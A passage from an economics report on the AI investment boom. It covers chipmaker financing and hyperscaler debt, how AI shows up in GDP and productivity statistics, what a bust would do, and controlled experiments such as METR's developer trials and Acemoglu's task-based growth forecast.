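Chipmakers can also support their customers with guarantees instead of investments. *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”* (许), a Chinese-language article on Bank of America research, describes how Nvidia guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue for six years, which makes banks willing to lend to them. Broadcom, another chipmaker, guaranteed $31 billion of a $35 billion debt package. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the guaranteed part but wanted 8.5% on riskier, unguaranteed notes. These guarantees cost the chipmakers little while business is good. If customers fail, the chipmaker loses future orders and must also pay their lenders, much as Lucent lost both its loans and its sales after the dot-com crash.

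The share of Nvidia's revenue that depends on such deals is uncertain, but OpenAI's part can be roughly estimated. If OpenAI received the whole $100 billion and spent it all on Nvidia chips in one year, it would account for 22% of Nvidia's revenue at the latest rate. Spread over five years, it would be about 4%. A second estimate uses OpenAI's $13.5 billion operating loss, which is roughly the part of its spending that customers don't cover. Even if all of that had gone to Nvidia, it would have been 12% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Deals with other customers, guarantees and chips that cloud companies buy in advance would add to these figures. Most of Nvidia's sales still go to companies with large profits from other businesses.

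Oracle depends much more heavily on OpenAI. Their contract is worth $300 billion, or about $60 billion a year if OpenAI pays evenly over five years, which is more than OpenAI's annualised revenue.

Circular deals have good arguments in their favour. Carmakers have long lent money to their customers, and a chipmaker is probably better than a bank at judging which AI companies will succeed. The best argument is that chips are scarce, so if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, investing in OpenAI changes who gets the chips but hardly changes how many Nvidia sells. This holds only during a shortage, and only if the other buyers are not also spending money from Nvidia or from hopeful investors.

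Anthropic's accounts also provide some evidence that AI companies' orders for computing don't depend entirely on money from their suppliers. Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet have all invested in Anthropic, but in the first half of 2026 its customers paid it more than its running costs. A company like this may spend an investor's money on orders from that investor, but payments from customers could have covered much of the computing anyway.

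### Negative cash flow and rising debt

Hyperscalers used to pay for new data centres out of their profits. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex, so a company with negative free cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. A box in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) describes how AI companies' free cash flow turned negative.

The box *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026) cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend a total of $5.5 trillion on capital expenditure by 2030. Croucher reports the box's finding that free cash flow turned negative this year at most US hyperscalers. Companies are increasingly borrowing to cover the shortfall. The November box is about who will repay the lenders, whereas the five ECB economists who predicted a fall in AI shares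 in August worried mainly about share prices.

Hyperscalers sold just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Goldman Sachs expects them to sell $250 billion in 2026 and $420 billion in 2027. Cash from operations still pays for most AI infrastructure. Bank of America expects eight large AI infrastructure companies to bring in $3.3 trillion from operations from 2026 to 2028 and put $3.7 trillion into capital spending, which leaves about 11% of that spending uncovered before dividends and share buybacks.

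Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. Suppose a hyperscaler leases a data centre that will open in 2028, at $1 billion a year for 15 years. It has promised to pay $15 billion, but under American accounting rules the lease doesn't count as a liability until the building is in use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies in mid-2026. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven.

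These totals are alarming, but they are not $4 trillion of hidden debt. ARPU points out that companies disclose the commitments, and that many will appear on balance sheets once leases start or goods arrive. Bank of America's similar total of $3.1 trillion includes $1.7 trillion of promised purchases, for which companies will get something in return. The ECB's total may count the same equipment more than once, because its list includes both Anthropic, which has promised to rent computers from Amazon, and Amazon, which has promised to buy or lease the equipment. The speed of the increase is more worrying, since Bank of America's total grew by $1.3 trillion in three months.

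Meta kept the debt for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana off its balance sheet by having a joint venture own the site and borrow the money. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the venture, which borrowed $27 billion and expects to repay it from Meta's rent. Landlords in such deals often worry that the tenant will leave before they recover their money, so the tenant promises to cover part of the loss if the building then sells for too little. Meta therefore still bears some of the risk.

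Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB conference, finds this kind of financing reassuring because pension funds and insurers can wait 20 years for their money, while frightened depositors can withdraw theirs from a bank overnight. His argument is sound for a building that lasts 20 years. It is much weaker for computing equipment, which accounts for two-thirds of the cost and may be obsolete before a long loan is half repaid.

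Oracle shows the clearest signs of strain. It sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026, according to the business school IESE, and rating agencies have since downgraded its debt. On 8 October the yearly price of insuring that debt against default reached a record 2.61% of the amount insured, higher than for other AI companies. If lenders recovered 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply about a 4% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk. By December, Xinhua reports, Oracle's shares had fallen to their lowest level in more than three years.

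Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote in November that the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing had raised their own interest costs but had only small and temporary effects on similar companies. Higher costs may limit the boom, since some companies postponed bond sales in July when lenders demanded higher interest. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, described the risks to financial stability as moderate, but it came out in January, before much of this borrowing.

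### Scarce computers and paying customers

The best evidence against a glut is that demand for AI computing exceeded supply in October 2026 and the price of capacity was rising. A hyperscaler that can rent out every chip immediately has a good reason to buy more. In the fibre boom, by contrast, carriers laid far more cable than anyone used.

However, investors' enthusiasm can cause a computing shortage, just as customers' needs can. If AI developers raise $100 billion and spend it on computing, computing prices rise whether or not anyone pays for the products they build. The shortage may also be easing. *Nvidia misses Friday deadline to file its 10-Q* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a CNBC report, mentions falling computing prices in early December.

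The price that users pay for AI has fallen much further. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and prices for leading models had reportedly dropped by more than half since June, partly because of cheap rivals that anyone can download. A developer that halves its price has to sell twice as many tokens to keep the same revenue. Selling at the lower price may still be profitable if better chips and models have also halved the developer's cost per token.

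Paying customers are stronger evidence that AI is useful than scarce chips are. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each spent more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Some are probably AI start-ups funded by investors, and others may be trying out products they will later drop. But so many companies outside the industry probably would not spend this much if AI did nothing for them. Contract renewals when budgets are tight will be a better test than the number of sign-ups during the boom.

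### Revenue is not the same as value

Investors can use company accounts to find out whether AI spending earned an adequate return, but they need to track cash from outside customers until the chips have worn out or become obsolete. The accounts will not measure how much AI was worth to the people who used it. Competition can cut developers' revenue while their customers gain more, as with the bookkeeping software described earlier.

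Revenue can also overstate the benefit. A firm might pay $1,000 a year for AI software because its competitors use it, and then find that its staff spend as much time correcting the software's mistakes as it saves them. Until the firm cancelled, the developer would report the same revenue as if the software had worked.

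## National statistics: AI investment, growth and productivity

Gross domestic product covers the whole economy, so it can include gains to AI companies' customers that don't appear in the AI companies' own accounts. But it also includes spending on building data centres, whether or not they prove useful. Economists using the same American statistics have estimated AI's share of growth at anywhere from zero for 2025 to more than nine-tenths for the first half of that year, mostly because they counted different things.

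### From a data centre to GDP

If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre in Virginia, including $60 billion on servers from Taiwan and Mexico, GDP rises by only $40 billion. Statisticians count the full $100 billion as investment, then subtract the $60 billion of imports because GDP measures only domestic production. The subtraction doesn't mean that imports harm the economy.

The United States imports most of its AI servers, even when an American company such as Nvidia designed the chips. Apricitas, a newsletter by the analyst Joseph Politano, puts American imports of computers and parts at a yearly rate of nearly $400 billion in late 2025. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) gives a reason to expect the imports to continue. Each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, but companies benefit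 only if they keep buying new equipment.

The official GDP figures may subtract too much for imports. Suppose Nvidia designs a $30,000 chip in California and pays a factory in Taiwan $5,000 to make it. If the statistics count a $30,000 import but leave out the $25,000 of American design and profit, they understate GDP by $25,000. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga mention this kind of gap in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) as one of several reasons the figures may understate AI's contribution.

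Once the data centre is running, its effect on GDP depends on who buys its services. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption. When an AI developer rents computers to train a model, the cost counts as investment in research, even if the model never generates revenue. When a law firm pays $1 million for AI software, the developer's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the law firm's falls by the same amount, because statisticians deduct what a firm buys from other firms. GDP rises only if the law firm does more work, or if staff it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

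Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the building work has. A rack of advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and cloud companies advertise similar racks for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a rack pays for itself in about a year. This estimate is optimistic because large customers negotiate discounts and the calculation assumes the racks are always busy. The calculation also assumes that most of the services go to final users, but some of the users it counts as final are AI developers training models with investors' money.

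### Why estimates range from zero to 92%

Different ways of counting a single data centre can produce almost this whole range. Suppose GDP grew by $120 billion in the year the company built its $100 billion centre, and nobody had built one the year before. An economist who ignores imports will attribute 83% of the growth to the centre if they count all of it, or 50% if they count only the servers. Subtracting imports lowers these figures to 33% and zero.

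Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, found that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. He put growth without these categories at an annual rate of only 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). However, he ignored imports, and the categories are much broader than AI, since they include photocopiers and medical instruments.

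Carpinelli and colleagues used nearly the same categories but subtracted technology imports, which reduced the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third.

AI's share of growth also depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. A contribution of one percentage point is 80% of growth if the economy grows by 1.25%, but only 25% if it grows by 4%. This helps to explain why economists at the St. Louis Fed arrived at a much lower share than Furman for the third quarter of 2025, when the economy was growing quickly. Gizmodo gives their figure as 39%. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) describes their method. S&P Global's figure of 80% for the first half of 2025 is a share of growth in private domestic demand rather than GDP,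 so it leaves out trade, government spending and inventories.

At the other extreme, Gizmodo quotes Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, as saying that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. According to Futurism, his reason is that most AI equipment is imported. Morningstar objects that this view omits the buildings, the cooling and power equipment, and the spending on AI services that statisticians treat as investment. In the Virginia example, this would mean subtracting $60 billion of imports from $60 billion of servers and leaving out the other $40 billion. Morningstar's estimate for 2025 is 0.4 percentage points, or 0.6 if the official figures had captured all the equipment.

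Goldman's analysts had themselves estimated in 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to American output since 2022, but that official GDP figures included only $45 billion of it (Fortune, 2025). "Basically zero" therefore describes the official figures more than what American companies produced.

AI's contribution to growth seems to have increased in 2026. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts an estimate of the related imports. By this measure, AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, attributes 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter to technology investment under the broadest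 definition, 44% under a narrower one, and 36% under the narrower one after subtracting imports.

| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | AI's or technology's contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| St. Louis Fed | Third quarter of 2025 | No | 39% |
| Morningstar | 2025 | Yes | 0.4 points |
| Politano, in TechSpot | 2025 | Yes | 0.2 of 2.2 points |
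| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Partly | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |

The estimates that subtract imports are fairly close together, and suggest that AI investment accounted for at most about a fifth of growth in 2025 and perhaps a third in early 2026. The 2026 figures are probably too high for AI alone, because both include all software. Soto and colleagues also subtract only part of computer imports, reasoning that some imported goods go to consumers. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, an August 2026 blog post, subtracts computer and chip imports in full and finds that these imports roughly cancel out the investment in all but one recent quarter.

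None of these calculations shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that data-centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because other kinds fell. In the last quarter of 2025, spending on computers and communications equipment rose at a 61% annual rate while spending on other equipment fell by 17%, according to an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026). AI's true contribution was smaller than the accounts suggest if data centres took electricians, power and credit that other companies would have used, but not if tariffs and uncertainty would have held those companies back anyway.

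### How large the boom is beside earlier ones

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that AI was on track to become the biggest economic bet in American history, ahead of the railways, the highways and the internet. Goddard (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, quotes the report's main figure of $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. The figure comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's projections and covers power systems, data centres and computing equipment. Zitron (2026), in *How Has AI Changed The Economy?*, objects that six of the eight years are estimates, which is a fair reason not to use 3.6% as a measure of investment already made.

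Measured shares vary with the definition, as the growth estimates do:

| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex, 2025 | 1.4% |
| AI data centres, hardware and networking, early 2026 | 1.4% |
| Data centres, computers and all software, late 2025 | 3.5% |
| AI infrastructure, projected average for 2025–2032 | 3.6% |
| Telecoms, at its peak in 2000 | 1.2% |
| Housing, at its peak in 2005 | 6.6% |

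The hyperscaler, telecoms and housing figures come from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), and the 3.5% comes from Apricitas. The remaining measured figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It is probably the best for the boom so far, because it counts only computer spending above the pre-2023 trend and leaves out software. By this measure, AI spending had doubled from 0.7% of GDP and was already a little above the telecoms peak, but far below housing.

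AI investment as a share of GDP also exaggerates how much lasting equipment the boom will leave behind. A railway or a house lasts for decades, but if a company replaces its chips every five years, much of its later spending only maintains its existing computing capacity.

### What the productivity figures show

American output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is respectable but well below the growth of more than 3% in the early 2000s.

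Quarterly figures are much less reliable. In the latest, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Two quarters earlier, the overall rate was just 0.3%, revised down from a first estimate of 0.8% (Quartz, 2026). The bureau had lowered output growth from 1.5% to 1% and left growth in hours at 0.7%. Productivity growth is roughly the difference between the two, so a half-point revision to output removed most of it.

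Revisions to the data can also raise measured productivity. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for most of 2024 and 2025 but did not change its output figures, which raised average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2% to 2.2% a year. The extra 0.2 points came from a better count of hours and should not be credited to AI.

Productivity growth has been faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s, and some people credit AI. Morningstar puts it at 1.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 1% from 2010 to 2019, but notes that the improvement began well before most companies used AI. It suggests that a shortage of workers led companies to buy labour-saving equipment. Goldman Sachs (2025) thinks AI is at least part of the reason, because technology and related industries made the largest contributions. But technology companies were already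 improving their productivity before ChatGPT.

Soto and colleagues looked for AI's effect on productivity by comparing industries. If AI is raising productivity, the gains should appear first in industries whose work AI can do, such as information, finance and professional services, and later or never in construction and hotels. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups they compared have stayed fairly steady. This is evidence against a large effect so far, but not against a small one, because an extra 0.2 percentage points a year would be hard to see in figures that vary this much.

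The boom can also raise productivity directly. Data centres employ few people, so their revenue adds much more to output than to hours worked. Apricitas estimates that the computing infrastructure industry added 0.57 percentage points to growth in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the industry's customers were AI developers spending investors' money on training. If developers spent $50 billion more in a year on training in American data centres, GDP would rise by about 0.15% and hours would hardly change. Productivity would therefore rise even if nobody outside the industry worked any faster, and it would fall back if investors stopped funding the training.

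### The productivity J-curve

Official figures may also understate AI's effects at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that a general-purpose technology requires a lot of investment that statisticians don't record, such as retraining staff and redesigning jobs. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies do this work and too high once it produces results. On a chart, it dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

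Suppose a firm's 100 employees sell $10 million of services a year. In the second year, ten of them stop serving customers and rewrite the firm's procedures so that everyone can use AI. In the third year, all 100 serve customers again, and the new procedures help them sell $10.3 million.

| Year | Sales | Unrecorded work on procedures | Growth in measured output per worker | Growth including unrecorded work |
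|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | None | | |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | $10.3 million | None | +14% | +3% |

The official figures show a slump and then a boom, but the firm actually made a single gain of 3%. Another reason measured total factor productivity is too high in the third year is that part of the extra $300,000 is a return on the $1 million of work on procedures. Statisticians never recorded that work as an investment, so they count the whole $300,000 as a gain in efficiency.

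Suppose the new procedures turn out to be useless. Sales return to $10 million in the third year, and measured productivity still jumps by 11%. A rebound alone therefore doesn't show that the investment worked. An observer has to compare the third year with the first.

The J-curve also has limits as an explanation of weak growth. If the firm keeps ten people working on procedures every year, measured productivity drops once and then grows normally. For unrecorded work to lower national productivity growth by one percentage point every year, companies would have to move another 1% of their staff's time to it each year. For a full-time employee, that is about 24 more minutes a week in the first year, 48 in the second and two hours by the fifth. This could be happening, but surveys of working time could detect a shift that large.

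### Gains that GDP leaves out

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge University, has long argued that GDP misses much of the value of digital services because many of them are free. If a tenant asks a free chatbot to explain a lease instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP falls by $300, although the tenant gets the same help and has $300 more to spend. GDP recovers if the tenant spends the money on something else and the lawyer finds another client, but it still leaves out the value of the chatbot's advice.

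Korinek and McKelvey argue in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* that conventional statistics hardly show the growth of AI itself. They estimate that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. That figure measures computing work, not its value to users. If production grows by 2,000% in a year, to 21 times its earlier level, and the price of each unit falls by 95%, customers spend only 5% more in total. They may have gained a great deal from the lower price, or they may be using the extra output for things they hardly care about. Korinek and McKelvey also propose a separate "AI GDP", which they put at about $250 billion for 2025, according to Import AI. That is less than 1% of the American economy.

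Both arguments are reasonable, but people can use them to excuse any disappointing figure. They can say AI is working if productivity rises, and if it doesn't, they can say the gains are hidden or, as in the comparison with factory electricity, still to come.

With better data, economists could tell whether AI's productivity gains are going unmeasured or don't exist. If the J-curve explanation is right, companies should be spending measurably more staff time on reorganisation, and those that reorganised first should by now be producing more than before. Soto and colleagues would look for a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI, and for productivity gains that follow capital spending. If AI has no large effect, early adopters will still be about as productive as other companies several years later.

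To measure the value of free services, researchers can instead offer people real money to give up a chatbot for a month and see how much they demand. They can also check whether chatbot users spend less on lawyers, tutors and translators. Neither test shows whether investors will recover their money.

### What would reverse if the boom ended

In a bust, companies would start fewer buildings and order less equipment, and their shareholders would feel poorer and spend less.

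Construction is the smallest of these. Apricitas puts spending on data-centre buildings at a yearly rate of $42 billion in late 2025, little more than 0.1% of GDP. Losing that spending would severely hurt towns that depend on the work, but the effect on the country would be small. Equipment orders are much larger, but many of the lost sales would be in Taiwan and Mexico. If Hatzius is right that AI investment added almost nothing to American growth in 2025, losing it would directly subtract almost nothing from growth.

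Spending out of share wealth is probably the largest part. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, supposes that American shares fall from 40 times earnings to 30. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose about $10 trillion. People cut their yearly spending by about two cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so spending would fall by about $200 billion a year, or 0.65% of GDP.

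The two-cent figure is an average that depends on who owns the shares. Knightley cites Federal Reserve research in which the richest fifth of households spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and everyone else spends 7.5 cents. If the richest fifth bore 90% of a loss, the average would be about 1.5 cents, and a $10 trillion fall would cut spending by $150 billion.

Knightley's estimate of the support from share wealth, $144 billion a year or 0.44% of GDP, is harder to accept. He assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each dollar of a $33 trillion rise in their financial assets, and he spreads that spending over three and a half years. Economists usually treat it as extra spending every year, as Bivens does, which would give about $500 billion a year. But Knightley also attributes the whole rise in wealth to AI, which is much too generous. The first error lowers his estimate and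 the second raises it, so the result may be roughly right by luck.

A rough total for a serious bust combines Bivens's loss of share wealth with a halving of AI investment from Epoch AI's 1.4% of GDP, using the import share from the Virginia example:

| Change in one year | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| AI investment halves | −0.7% |
| Imports fall by 60% of that amount | +0.4% |
| Households lose $10 trillion of share wealth | −0.65% |
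| Total | about −0.9% |

This is close to Bivens's total of nearly 1%, which he reaches by rounding up both the wealth effect and the extra AI investment. He thinks a sudden loss of that size could be near the threshold for a recession. In *Strong growth and firm inflation to prompt more hikes*, a more optimistic forecast, Capital Economics expects growth of about 2.5% in the coming year. Subtracting 0.9 points would leave the economy growing slowly. But the table leaves out later effects, such as laid-off builders spending less and lenders becoming more cautious. Bivens saw little sign of fragile financing, but his data ended in 2025, before most of the recent borrowing.

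The fall in share prices up to 20 November was a smaller version of this. If households' shares fell by 11.6%, as the S&P 500 did, households lost about $4.6 trillion, enough to reduce spending by about 0.3% of GDP if prices stay down. In August, Econbrowser had calculated that a year without growth in household wealth would reduce GDP growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point, and that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to stop wealth growing for a year. The autumn fall was larger than 7%, but it started in October, when the index was higher than in June.

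An AI bust would do more economic damage if it came later, when spending is expected to be higher. Slok reports that forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, more than twice the 2025 share. He notes that the collapse of the telecoms boom, which was smaller, tipped the economy into a recession, though the mildest since the Second World War.

Morningstar argues that interest rates could limit the damage from a fall in AI investment, because they may already be offsetting part of the boost that investment gives to growth. When AI companies compete for builders, electricity and chips, prices rise, and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to slow inflation. Higher rates then discourage people from building houses and other companies from investing. Capital Economics expected two more quarter-point increases, partly because of strong AI investment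 and the rising cost of AI equipment. Knightley notes that expensive mortgages are holding back home building.

In a bust the process would reverse, and cheaper loans would help builders and manufacturers replace some of the lost spending. Share prices can fall in a week, but this replacement would take longer, because families newly able to afford a mortgage still have to find a house and builders need months to start one. The Fed might also hesitate to cut rates quickly if inflation stays above its 2% target until 2028, as Capital Economics expects.

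Productivity might well rise during a bust, as it did after the dot-com crash. Some people would then credit AI for gains that came from cost cutting, and the official figures alone could not show the real cause.

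## Controlled experiments and the growth forecasts built on them

In a controlled experiment, researchers decide by chance who may use AI, so the groups with and without it are alike on average. If one group does better, AI is probably the reason. National statistics have no such comparison group, so economists have based growth forecasts on experiments in which people wrote or answered customers faster. The experiments are good evidence about particular tasks, but the growth forecasts are much less certain and range from under 1% to about 9% over ten years.

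### The early experiments

In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals with college degrees and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. This group took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most. Two weeks later, people from the ChatGPT group were twice as likely as the others to use it in their jobs.

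A percentage saving in time allows a larger percentage gain in output. If a writing task that used to take an hour now takes 36 minutes, the time saving is 40%, but a writer with enough work to fill the day could produce 67% more.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool to suggest replies. According to a summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), productivity rose by 14 to 15% on average and by 34% for beginners. The tool was trained on the best agents' chats, so its suggestions passed their methods on to new agents. The company introduced the tool in stages, and the economists compared agents who had it with agents still waiting, so the study was not strictly an experiment.

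The largest early gain came from programming. Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Gains were smaller when programmers did their normal work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in all. Developers who used an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error runs from about 6% to 46%.

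### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, doubted that these results carried over to difficult programming. They work for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. They pointed out that Peng's web server task was unlike most software work and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data. Trials in real companies counted finished pieces of work, which could overstate the gain because a programmer with AI may split the same work into more pieces.

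The researchers recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which has code anyone can read and help improve, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

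When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

The table shows the results for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
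|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the developers 19% slower, but after the trial they believed it had made them 20% faster. They were usually right about which tasks would take long, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

The recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large, much of the important information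 about them was not written down, the AI was unreliable, and the developers used it too readily because they overestimated it. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt quicker, but the evidence on this was unclear.

Because the study had only 16 developers, the slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects, and that better models might soon help even on these large ones. The gap between what the developers believed and what the study measured is more important for judging the AI boom. Many reports of gains from AI rest on this kind of impression, and here even experts misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

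### Does the slowdown still hold?

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who had also been in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI (range 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (range 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part for this reason, though a pay cut to $50 an hour also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

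Holding back tasks like these can hide much of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer holds back from the trial three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 14%.

METR therefore thinks that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. This is reasonable, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because those developers were also confident that AI helped them. A developer's refusal to work without AI shows that they like it or believe in it, but not that it makes them faster.

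Better pay would not solve another problem. Developers often started an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, and worked on something else while it ran, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken. METR is now considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing.

Nobody has yet shown whether people judge AI's effects better than they did in 2025. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March and forecast that it would be 2.5 times as high a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

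### Trials and studies of AI agents in 2026

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports one of the longest trials so far. Anthropic researchers recruited social scientists who didn't yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. After six months, this group had started 14% more data-based research projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

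Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more papers may follow. The researchers may also later drop the extra projects. The trial measured the effect of offering an agent, which is weaker than the effect of using one. By the end, 34% of the group offered an agent used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group, so for this task the offer changed the habits of only about one researcher in eleven.

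Anthropic also followed researchers who had already chosen to use agents, and they produced more research than the others. That comparison alone doesn't show that the agents caused the difference, because energetic researchers may be quicker to try new tools.

The same doubt applies to a much larger study at Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers for about four months. It estimates that engineers who took up Claude Code or Microsoft's own Copilot agent completed 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to approve) than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted the whole period, so the novelty of the tools does not fully explain it. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who already produced the most code were the most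 likely to try them.

Outside programming, AI agents have increased output without always improving quality. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with another person or with an AI agent. The teams with an agent made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but their images were no better and their advertisements were more alike.

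*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Roughly half of them supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries, and they took over when it got stuck. Chats became shorter, but customers gave clearly lower ratings to the kind of chat the agent handled. Workers were good at rescuing a chat when the agent had met a technical problem, but bad at it when the customer was already angry. Overall ratings hardly changed, partly because fewer than 10% of chats were simple enough for the agent, and partly because workers could pay more attention to the rest.

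None of these studies found a slowdown like the one in 2025. They suggest that agents now help many people do more of a given task, though how much more depends heavily on the task and on what the researchers count.

### From tasks to the whole economy

To turn such results into a growth forecast, economists usually rely on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For AI, it takes this form:

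gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for $5 of every $100 that an economy spends on production. If AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, the same work costs $4, and $1 of labour and equipment is free to produce something else. Total factor productivity rises by about 1%, which is 5% × 20%. A large change in how every bookkeeper works could therefore have only a small effect on productivity across the economy.

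Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this formula for the best-known cautious forecast in 2024. He estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks over ten years and make them 14.4% cheaper:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

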